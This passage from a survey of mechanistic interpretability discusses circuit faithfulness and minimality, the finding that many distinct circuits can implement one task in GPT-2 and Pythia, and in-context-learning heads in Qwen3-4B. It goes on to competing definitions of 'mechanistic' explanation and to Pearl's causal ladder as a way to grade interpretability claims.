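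Even the choice of replacement prompt can reverse a result, as Gao and Gao (2026) found through their own mistake in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They study how the language model Qwen3-4B labels a sentence after seeing labelled examples. They measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. With made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", the intact model's margin was 0.55. They kept 79 of the model's 1,152 attention heads and replaced the output of the other heads, at the end of the prompt, with those heads' output on a different prompt.

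In the first version of this test, the replacement prompt contained the same sentences with another pair of made-up labels. Because that prompt followed the same pattern as the original, the replaced heads could still contribute, and the margin rose by 0.49. With a properly matched replacement, the margin fell by 0.28. The first version had therefore made the same 79 heads seem to produce almost twice the model's margin, when they produced about half of it.

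Requiring a circuit to work for a whole range of replacement values makes such scores less arbitrary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for image models, using software that can prove properties of a neural network. A circuit passes if its output stays close to the full model's for every value the removed parts could take on inputs from a continuous region.

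### Four grades of minimality

Once researchers have fixed a test of faithfulness, they still have to decide when a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network that combines six parts by exclusive-or. The exclusive-or of two bits, written ⊕, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, so any value combined with itself gives 0. For the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the parts are:

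- *v*₁ = *x*₂
- *v*₂ = *x*₁ and *v*₃ = *x*₁
- *v*₄ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ and *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂
- *v*₆ = *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂, which is always 0

The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, as do *v*₄ and *v*₅, so the network outputs *x*₂. A set of parts is faithful if combining them also gives *x*₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks it | All six parts |
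| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | *v*₂ and *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | *v*₁ |

The locally minimal circuit is the surprising one. Here are its outputs, which should match *x*₂:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | All three parts | Without *v*₁ | Without *v*₂ | Without *v*₂ and *v*₃ |
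|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing *v*₁ or *v*₂ gives two wrong answers, and removing *v*₃ has the same effect as removing *v*₂. Yet removing *v*₂ and *v*₃ together does no harm, because each only cancels the other. All three parts would pass Wang and colleagues' minimality test, and a search that removes one part at a time would keep them all. Even to reach this grade of minimality, where no single part can be removed, the basic method has to keep retesting the remaining parts, and the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of parts.

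Higher grades don't guarantee a unique circuit either. The circuit containing only *v*₁ and the one containing *v*₂ and *v*₄ don't overlap, but both are faithful on every input and neither contains a smaller faithful circuit. This network has five such subset-minimal circuits: *v*₁ alone, and either copy of *x*₁ paired with either copy of *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂. The only reason to choose *v*₁ is that it is the smallest, and nothing about the network makes the smallest circuit the real one.

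### Circuits with almost no edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives like these in GPT-2. Their search learns which edges to switch on. It favours small sets of edges that can do the task alone and without which the rest of the model can't do it. After finding one set, they search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They call the results "sheaves" rather than circuits, because each has to work with all other edges set to zero.

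For the sentences about Mary and John, one set of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289 each produced the right name every time. The sets shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in either. This overlap is very small, though about twice what two random sets of the same sizes would share. On eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and accuracy was between 91% and 100%.

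With more searches, fewer edges appeared in every set. After 20 searches for the Mary and John task, only 11 edges did. When the researchers dropped the penalty and varied only the random starting values, 20 edges appeared in every set.

Results from other search methods also varied. The edges that ACDC kept depended on the order in which it tested the heads within a layer. Edge attribution patching chose different edges when only the names in the sentences changed. Edge pruning was more consistent when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The two least similar circuits then overlapped by 34%, compared with 6% when the method only had to get the name right. Some of the variation therefore comes from using an easy test, which more sets of edges can pass.

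Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose six edges push the model towards the right name by 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the model chooses that name if the total is at least 3. The edge worth 3 is a circuit by itself, and each edge worth 2 forms another with an edge worth 1, so there are three circuits with no edges in common. A real model has thousands of edges and far more ways to reach the required total.

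They conclude that a task has no single privileged mechanism, and that each circuit is one of many active when the model runs normally. They distinguish these circuits from GPT-2's backup heads, which do little until other heads are missing.

These circuits differ in nearly all their edges, but the few they share account for much of their accuracy, so counting shared edges overstates how separate the circuits are. The 11 edges common to all 20 sets get over 90% of the names right on their own, and just three of them get 86.7% right. Those three connect the input to the first MLP layer, that layer to a head in a late layer, and the head to the output. Removing these three edges from the circuits that contained them reduced average accuracy to 52.3%.

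Chen and colleagues reply that none of the three edges is necessary. Removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduces it to about 31%. This is the reverse of the exclusive-or example, where removing one part did more damage than removing two. They also searched separately for each order in which the names can appear, and found working circuits that used none of the three edges.

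That last result may have more to do with how the task is defined than with the model. If the two word orders need different circuits, "indirect object identification" may be one name for two behaviours. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found that circuits for single prompts of this kind fall into families by sentence template.

### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues held the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. The model sees five words, followed by a target word and ten distractors. It then sees the first five words again and has to produce the target. The researchers took the words from four frequency bands, plus a control group sampled according to natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

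At first the circuits seemed to specialise. In the largest model, an average of only about 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. In all five models, circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges shared by all conditions and added those that ACDC had selected for only one condition. In the largest model, these raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they were selected for and by 73 points on the others. So edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the edges shared by all conditions and a complete circuit.

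ACDC's results also varied between runs for the same frequency band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs for a band, but each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' test data as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent differences "phantom specialization". They suggest that search algorithms sample from an equivalence class, a group of circuits that do the same job with different edges.

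To check whether these tests could tell different mechanisms apart, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, they confirmed by ablation that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21% on average, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when the difference is this large.

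Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing circuits by their edges rather than by whole components. Source-level scores include many unselected connections, so they hide missing edges and the fact that different sets of edges can do the same job.

### Many mechanisms, or many descriptions of one?

The two papers, which share a co-author (Jingcheng Niu), report that different searches return different edges. Chen and colleagues treat circuits with little overlap as competing mechanisms, but Bayat Makou and colleagues do not consider different edges enough evidence of different mechanisms.

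Finding several circuits for one behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The search may be noisy, one computation may contain several sets of edges that are each enough for the task, or the model may run redundant mechanisms side by side. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that only ablating several circuits together could give evidence specifically for redundancy.

Chen and colleagues' results count against the simplest kind of redundancy, in which a second, separate mechanism keeps working when the first fails, with the rest of the model intact. When they removed the first set of edges for the Mary and John task, 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 edges remained, along with the rest of the model. If the two sets were independent mechanisms, the model should still have done the task, but its accuracy was 46%. The second set must either depend on some of the 96 edges it shares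 with the first or work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

But the Pythia results can't show that Chen's two circuits perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't search for circuits that avoid each other's edges, and the circuits they found overlapped much more than Chen's. Their strongest causal test, which swapped activations between frequency bands, worked best in later layers, where a swap may only transfer an answer the model has already computed. Their better evidence for a common mechanism is that, in the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the core shared by all conditions.

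A more direct comparison would run each of Chen's circuits alone and swap an intermediate value, such as the signal for which name comes first. If the same swap changed both circuits' answers in the same way, that would suggest they implement one algorithm through different edges. High accuracy in both circuits is compatible with one algorithm or two. The results so far are good evidence that many different sets of edges are sufficient for a task, but much weaker evidence that the task has many mechanisms.

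### A circuit with ninety readers

Gao and Gao describe a mechanism at a level where the exact list of parts matters less. Their prompts contain up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels. For example, complaints might have the label "bar" and compliments the label "foo". The last sentence has no label, and the model has to supply one. They propose that Qwen3-4B does this in three steps:

1. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers add the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment) to the residual stream at its label.
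2. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy them.
3. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

Another signal, which depends on whether any label has appeared twice, helps to switch the readers on.

The 79 heads from the earlier example include parts of all three kinds. They keep about 60% of the model's margin, ranging from 49% to 77% depending on the labels and the replacement values. Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words. With the resulting 189 heads, the margin on made-up labels rose from 0.55 to 1.44, well above the intact model's. Most of the increase comes from leaving out heads that, on balance, lower the margin.

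Gao and Gao call the larger circuit complete within the layers that matter, because removing the remaining heads there no longer lowers the margin. But the larger circuit is less faithful by Wang and colleagues' measure, which also penalises a circuit for scoring above the model. Its gap is 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the smaller circuit. It contains enough heads to find the right label but doesn't explain why the model's margin is as small as it is. Both tests replace heads only at the end of the prompt, so they cover how the model reads the stored labels but not how it writes them.

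No single reader or brake is necessary. Removing the most important reader lowers the margin by only 0.09, whereas removing twenty readers together lowers it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers has almost no effect. Gao and Gao explain that no single head is necessary because none directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads.

The readers aren't interchangeable, though. Removing seventeen of the twenty lowered the margin for one kind of label by 0.89. Multiplying the output of the other three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse.

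This is not a circuit if the word requires a short list of parts that each matter alone. The readers and brakes fail local minimality, unless the test is strict enough to count a change of a few hundredths as a failure. They might still pass Wang and colleagues' version, which removes other heads first, but Gao and Gao haven't run it. Gao and Gao argue that a population of heads is still a circuit in the ordinary sense, because it reads from one specific direction and writes to another, even though no single head is responsible.

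The evidence for the connections supports their use of the word "circuit". In one test, they changed the class of an example sentence and patched only the output of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original. This reproduced about 60% of the full change in the margin. They also found writers, readers and brakes in two other models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but with different heads in each role. In Qwen, for instance, two heads account for much of the representation of the new sentence's class, while in the other models it is spread over many heads. So a behaviour might have one circuit if "circuit" means an arrangement of roles, and many if it means a list of heads or edges.

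### Can the evidence pick out one explanation?

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence can distinguish it from the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to check every candidate. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the study, the networks computed simple logical functions, and each had several circuits that made no errors. One circuit could also have several interpretations, and one network could match several algorithms under interventions. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

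One circuit can have two interpretations. For example, a neuron whose output is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high means "true". If high means "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the neuron computes "or". Nothing inside the circuit determines which interpretation is right, but a connection to something outside it might, for example if a high input always means that a word is present.

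Chen and colleagues note that these networks were much simpler than language models and that the study defined circuits differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues see their own results as evidence that the problem persists in models with over a billion parameters.

One reply is that researchers don't need a unique circuit. If every circuit in an equivalence class makes the same predictions, a researcher can use any of them, or describe the class by what its members share. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly advise running a search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

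The reply works for predicting a model's answers on the kind of input the tests covered. Repairing a model is harder, because circuits that give the same output on every input can predict different effects from the same edit. In the exclusive-or network, disabling *v*₂ changes the output from *x*₂ to *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂. The circuit made up of *v*₂ and *v*₄ predicts this correctly, while the circuit *v*₁ predicts no change. If someone disables *v*₁ instead, the output is always 0. The circuit *v*₁ predicts this correctly, while the circuit made up of *v*₂ and *v*₄ predicts no change.

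For repair, the circuits in a class have to respond in the same way to the planned edits. Someone who wanted to stop GPT-2 from completing the Mary and John sentences might find the three-edge circuit and cut one of its edges. The full model would still get at least 99.8% of the names right, even though the circuit's edges form a single chain and one cut should be enough to break it.

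## What makes interpretability research mechanistic?

Researchers who search for circuits usually call their work mechanistic interpretability. "Mechanistic" suggests an explanation that gives the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Researchers don't agree on how many of the steps an explanation has to cover, or on what evidence shows that the network takes them.

### Olah's contrast with saliency maps

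Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the series of articles that opened with "Zoom In" in March 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that machine learning at that time mostly meant classifying images, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps.

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image mattered most to a network's answer. In the simplest version, a researcher calculates, for each pixel, how much the score for "dog" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. The map might highlight the dog's ears, but it doesn't show what the network did with them.

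Two networks could each take in two numbers, *x* and *y*, and output their product by different methods. One multiplies them directly. The other calculates (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, the identity that turned out to be the wrong explanation of modular addition. For the inputs 3 and 2, both networks output 6, and in both, a tiny increase in *x* raises the output by twice that amount, while a tiny increase in *y* raises it by three times that amount. Their saliency maps are the same for every input, because the maps depend only on how the output varies with the input. Finding out which method a network uses therefore requires looking inside it.

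Olah has confirmed more than once that he chose the term to separate the study of circuits from saliency methods, which other researchers were increasingly criticising. The first explicit definition came in 2021, when "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" described mechanistic interpretability as trying to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The organisers of a 2024 workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference, used similar words. Neither definition specifies which methods count or how to tell whether the reverse engineering has succeeded.

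### Causal mechanisms, or anything inside the model

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use:

- the narrow technical sense, for research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms;
- the broad technical sense, for any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights;
- the narrow cultural sense, for any research that comes from the mechanistic interpretability community;
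- the broad cultural sense, for any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

The cultural senses are about people rather than explanations, and the next section deals with them.

In the narrow technical sense, interpretability research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms among a model's intermediate activations and uses them to explain at least part of the path from input to output. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some of the model's variables (the causes) into others (the effects). This definition excludes purely behavioural tests, in which a researcher varies the prompt and records the answers. It also excludes studies of a model's internals that don't establish causes, such as showing that a neuron tends to be active on Arabic text.

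Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone who tries to reverse-engineer a network makes this causal commitment, whether or not they mention it. The claim that an attention head performs some task, for example, is a claim about cause and effect.

Many researchers now use "mechanistic" in the broad sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect this shift was inevitable, since nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first inspecting its parts. They also observe that current mechanistic research rarely mentions causality.

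In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) try to cover both groups with a more recent definition. They define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They divide its methods into those based on observation, such as visualising weights and activations, and those based on intervention. They note that probing is much older than the term "mechanistic interpretability" but that researchers now often classify it as mechanistic.

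This classification is hard to reconcile with the definition. A probe that recognises French text gives a direction and an accuracy score, and neither is an algorithm. Perhaps the classification means only that probing can help find an algorithm. In that case, "mechanistic" describes the aim of a research programme, and a result can be part of the programme without being a mechanistic explanation itself.

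### Does the explanation have to cover the whole path?

Some researchers define "mechanistic" even more narrowly than the narrow technical definition does. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, recent work on causality in neural networks reserves the term for explanations that give a complete causal path from the model's input, through its intermediate representations, to its output.

Induction heads alone do not meet this requirement. Suppose a model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". An induction head at the last "A" attends to an earlier "B" and raises the score for "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how attending to an earlier "B" leads it to predict "B".

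The previous-token head explains part of what is missing, which is how the induction head finds the right place. The induction head's effect on the output is a bigger problem, because its contribution is only one of many that add up to the final scores. In the Mary and John sentences, the answer isn't the token that the induction heads would normally promote. So knowing how a model's induction heads work isn't enough to know what the model will predict.

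The definition excludes most early work in the field, and few researchers have adopted it. It would also exclude the curve circuit in InceptionV1, which stops at an early layer. Olah coined the word "mechanistic" to describe this research, so it would be odd if the research didn't qualify. Defenders of the strict definition could reply that the curve circuit is part of a mechanistic explanation, and that a field can make progress through partial explanations as long as nobody mistakes them for complete ones.

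### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

Philosophers of science were arguing about mechanisms well before 2020, mostly with examples from biology. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one.

The pair of heads that completes repeated patterns fits this well. The entities are the two heads and the residual stream, and the activities are attending, writing and copying. The organisation matters as much as the parts, because the two heads couldn't complete the pattern if they swapped layers.

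Other philosophers have defined mechanisms differently. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, for example, defined a mechanism in 2005 as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* reports that most philosophers in this tradition have tried to describe how scientists use the idea rather than give necessary and sufficient conditions for it. According to another edition of the entry, an older root of the tradition is an account of scientific discovery as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a system into parts and work out what each part does.

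On all these accounts, a mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, and the researcher chooses which one. This makes the dispute about induction heads less serious. If the phenomenon is "the model attends to the token that followed last time, and raises its score", the two heads are the mechanism, with nothing important missing, but if it is "the model predicts B", they are only part of the mechanism. The end-to-end definition in effect allows only one kind of phenomenon, the model's final output.

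An explanation can be complete at one level of description and still leave gaps at the level below. Williams and colleagues explain that mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, so what counts as a simple activity at one level has its own mechanism at the level below. In the example of the two heads, "the head attends to B" is a single step, but it can be explained in terms of queries and keys, and these can be explained in terms of the weights that produce them. Williams and colleagues add that no level is inherently more mechanistic than another, and that lower levels aren't more real than higher ones. A description in terms of whole heads can therefore be as mechanistic as one in terms of neurons.

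They also object to the common contrast between mechanistic research and research on behaviour. Researchers identify the phenomenon to be explained by observing behaviour, and odd behaviour can reveal which algorithm a system is running. For example, the sparse model averages over tokens to judge how deeply nested a list is, so it should fail on long lists, and it does. Someone could have noticed those failures first and guessed that the model was averaging, but they would still have had to check its internals, because other algorithms might also fail on long lists.

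### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to give exact conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A **model-level** explanation is about the neural network rather than the larger system, which includes the software around it. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and a separate program picks one. If the model gives "Paris" 60% and "Lyon" 40%, and the program picks "Lyon", a model-level explanation covers the probabilities but not the choice. Tools, prompting strategies and combinations of models also belong to the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the study of a model's written reasoning on the system side as well. They admit that this boundary is a historical accident, since someone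 could look for causal mechanisms in a whole system. The boundary also limits what the explanations can do, because people mostly deal with systems, and interacting models may behave in ways that no study of one model would predict.

An explanation is **ontic** if the things it mentions exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that falls off a desk. "The aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" describes causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. A "feature" in an explanation of a network may likewise be a useful idea that doesn't correspond to anything in the network.

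Their test for existence is based on an argument from the philosophy of science. If a theory keeps making successful new predictions, its success would be a miracle if the things it describes were not at least approximately real. Similarly, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at each layer, and those activations behave as representations should when someone intervenes on them, we have reason to think the explanation describes something real.

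The argument is weaker when several explanations succeed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by the same two authors, mentions a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and proposed different mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations appeared valid, but they were inconsistent with each other. At least one group had therefore described something that wasn't there, and its explanation had succeeded without a miracle. The many circuits with almost no edges in common raise a similar difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that their test compares activations layer by layer, which is stricter than comparing outputs. In the example of the two multiplying networks, an explanation based on squares would match both networks' outputs but only one network's intermediate values.

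**Causal-mechanistic** means that the explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with three other ways to explain something:

- by correlation, as when someone predicts high ice cream sales from a report of a shark attack (hot weather probably causes both);
- by purpose, as when someone says that the heart is there to pump blood;
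- by a general law, as when someone says that a metal rod expanded because metals expand when heated.

The causal-mechanistic explanation of why the rod gets longer when heated is that its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. Interpretability papers contain all three of the rejected kinds of explanation. "This latent is active on French text" is a correlation, "this head is for copying names" gives a purpose, and a formula that relates a model's error to its size is a law.

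This condition repeats the end-to-end requirement, and few published explanations meet it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the 2023 analysis of modular addition as an example of an explanation that matches a model's internal steps. But even that analysis had a gap at the MLP layer, and the first explanation proposed for that step was wrong.

**Falsifiable** means that the explanation yields predictions that a test could contradict, such as "Copying this activation will change the answer from 9 to 10." A claim like "This neuron has something to do with language" is too vague for a test to contradict.

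People can protect even a testable explanation by adding exceptions to it. If a latent for French text doesn't activate on headlines, a researcher might amend the label to "French, except headlines", and then amend it again. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore recommends a further virtue from the physicist David Deutsch, that an explanation should be hard to vary. It gives explanations a score:

score = log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

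An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score. For example, adding an exception that improves the first term by 2 but adds 5 to the complexity lowers the score by 3.

The four conditions don't rule out explanations that are too complex to be useful, so complexity has to be considered separately. A list of every multiplication and addition that a network performs on a prompt meets all four. It describes the model, refers only to numbers that actually occur inside it, leaves no gaps and would be wrong if any entry were wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this list the "straightforward explanation". They accept that it is available for every network but is usually a bad explanation, because it is long and teaches people nothing. The four conditions are meant to determine which explanations are mechanistic, and *Evaluating Explanations* covers which of those are good.

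The definition is too strict to describe what researchers do, but it works better as a proposal for what "mechanistic" should mean. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that causal-mechanistic and ontic explanations are necessary to the field as active researchers practise it, which is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's observation that the field rarely mentions causality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that research outside the definition can be just as valuable.

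The proposal hasn't become standard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) notes in a footnote that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The paper says mechanistic interpretability is largely qualitative because functions that are meaningful to people are hard to characterise mathematically. It suggests that theorists could start by formalising four assumptions behind the research: that features are directions, that features and circuits sit in particular parts of a model, that each matters for only a small fraction of inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A network could break any of these assumptions and still have mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. The "onion" networks, for example, break the first by using magnitude to store the order of tokens, and they work well.

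### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues instead grade the evidence for each claim, so it matters less which papers count as mechanistic. Their scale comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who divided questions about causes into three levels, usually drawn as the rungs of a ladder. Evidence from one level can't establish a claim at a higher level.

Their running example is refusal, when a model declines a request.

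| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations in this layer predict refusal? | Someone can read refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt |
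| Counterfactual | For a prompt that the model answered, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same holds for other prompts |

Reading a property with a probe establishes an association, while intervention tests whether the network uses that property. Joshi and colleagues cite Elazar and colleagues, who found that how easily a probe can extract a property isn't correlated with how important the property is to the model's task.

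The difference between interventional and counterfactual questions is easier to miss. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts, and after an intervention it refuses 60. The intervention may have switched 20 prompts from answer to refusal and left the rest unchanged, or it may have switched every prompt, turning the 40 refusals into answers and the 60 answers into refusals. The average effect is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine what would have happened with a particular prompt.

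This problem is severe in medicine because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. With a network, a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only one thing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene precisely at any point. So a researcher can often determine the counterfactual for a single run. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when activation patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

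They also place claims of necessity and uniqueness on the top rung, such as "this is *the* circuit for the behaviour", and these are harder to establish. Patching a set of heads can show that the set is enough to shift the output, but other sets might be enough too. Researchers usually respond by testing in both directions, restoring the heads in a corrupted run and corrupting them in a normal one. This tests necessity on those inputs but doesn't rule out every alternative. It might have been clearer to treat these problems separately from the ladder, since a researcher could know exactly what would have happened on every prompt and still have several candidate circuits.

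The same reasoning applies to steering. If adding a vector makes a model more polite, the experiment shows that the vector can be used to control politeness. Joshi and colleagues don't think this shows that the model represents politeness along that vector. The vector may mix several properties, or act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The evidence would be stronger if the vector also worked on new kinds of text, affected little besides politeness, and combined with the model's other computations as a variable for politeness should.

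### Do papers claim more than they show?

Joshi and colleagues believe that papers often present evidence from one rung in the language of a higher one. To measure this, they took 186 claims from 50 papers and rated the method behind each claim separately from its wording. Linear probing, for instance, is on the first rung and ablation on the second. They rated the wording using a list of terms, with "predicts" on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" on the third.

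Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 99 (53.5%) used language from a higher rung than their method. The gap was one rung in 76 of these and two in the other 23. Among the larger groups, papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, compared with 35% for applied papers. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the mismatch.

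A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial rating under human supervision, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the claims independently. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models may also share biases from training on the same literature. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

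The list of verbs is a bigger weakness than the use of language models. Many researchers say that a layer "encodes" a property when they mean that a probe can read it, and "the circuit" may just mean the one that the paper found. Very few methods reach the third rung, but the list automatically puts the plainest description of a finding ("this head moves names") there, which almost guaranteed a high rate. When the researchers stopped counting 12 claims that depended only on conventional wording of this kind, the rate fell to 47%. They also rated hedged claims as if they were unhedged, although the notes record an explicit hedge in only three of the 99.

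Joshi and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say they measured how readers might misunderstand the papers, not whether the findings are wrong, and that nobody should cite the figure as evidence that the field is unreliable.

The 23 claims with a two-rung gap are the most convincing part of the study. They typically rest on observation alone, such as a probe's accuracy, but their wording suggests that the model uses what the probe found. Moving "encodes" down to the second rung removes most of the one-rung gaps, but the two-rung claims still go beyond their evidence. They make up about one claim in eight, which is less striking than one in two but depends less on how strictly you read a verb.

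### Five findings under each definition

The definitions disagree most clearly when we apply them to the same findings. In the table, the probe recognises French text, and nobody has tested it with an intervention. The dictionary unit is a sparse autoencoder latent labelled from the text that activates it, and nobody has ablated it. The steering vector changes the model's behaviour as intended, but nobody has tested it further. The indirect object circuit consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

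| Finding | Broad technical sense | Narrow technical sense | Complete path from input to output | Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | No | No | No, it gives only a correlation | Association |
| Saliency map | No | No | No | No, it gives no steps | Intervention, but only on the input |
| Steering vector | Yes | Doubtful | No | No, it leaves out what comes before and after the vector | Intervention |
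| Dictionary unit, not ablated | Yes | No | No | No, it gives only a correlation, and the unit may not be real | Association |
| Indirect object circuit | Yes | Yes | Not quite | Not quite, because gaps remain | Intervention |

The saliency map is the only finding in the table that isn't mechanistic in any sense, even though it contains causal information, which an untested probe doesn't. Its slopes give the exact effect of very small changes to the pixels, but causal evidence about only the network's input and output isn't enough to make a finding mechanistic.

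The technical definitions of "mechanistic" treat the probe and the untested dictionary latent the same way, apart from the extra doubt about whether the latent exists. Researchers choose a probe's label before training it and label a latent after finding it, but in both cases the evidence is a correlation between activations and texts. None of the technical definitions supports calling the latent mechanistic and the probe old-fashioned.

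The steering vector is a doubtful case of mechanistic research in the narrow sense. It has a causal effect on the output, but the model may never produce that effect by itself. If so, the researcher has found a way to change the model's output but not one of the model's mechanisms.

The indirect object circuit comes closest to the strict definitions. It runs from the names in the prompt to the score for the answer, and interventions support the roles assigned to its heads. The remaining gaps are the unexplained MLP layers and the mixed sets of heads that failed the completeness test.

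The curve circuit is hard to place in the last column. Olah and colleagues worked it out largely by reading weights, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka count visualising weights as observation. But unlike a correlation in the data, a weight determines how much one neuron's activation changes another's, so someone who has read all the relevant weights correctly can work out the effect of an intervention without performing it. The researchers left out many of the weaker weights, so they could have missed some that mattered. The artificial curve detectors with hand-set weights were a check on this, because they contained only the connections that the explanation mentioned.

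## Does "mechanistic interpretability" now name a community?

Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the label "mechanistic" often describes a paper's authors rather than their methods or aims. They argue that papers using the same method for the same purpose often get different labels, which wouldn't happen if a technical definition decided which papers are mechanistic. Much of the older research on language models fits one of the technical definitions, but people don't always call it mechanistic.

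"Mechanistic" has two cultural senses. In the narrow sense, it describes research from the community that grew out of Olah's Circuits articles. In the broad sense, it describes all research on interpreting AI, especially language models. The broad sense developed as researchers outside that community started using its name for their own work.

### How two communities came to study language models

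By 2016, some researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were studying what neural networks learn about grammar. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. Interest grew when transformers became dominant in the field. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences. In 2020, ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

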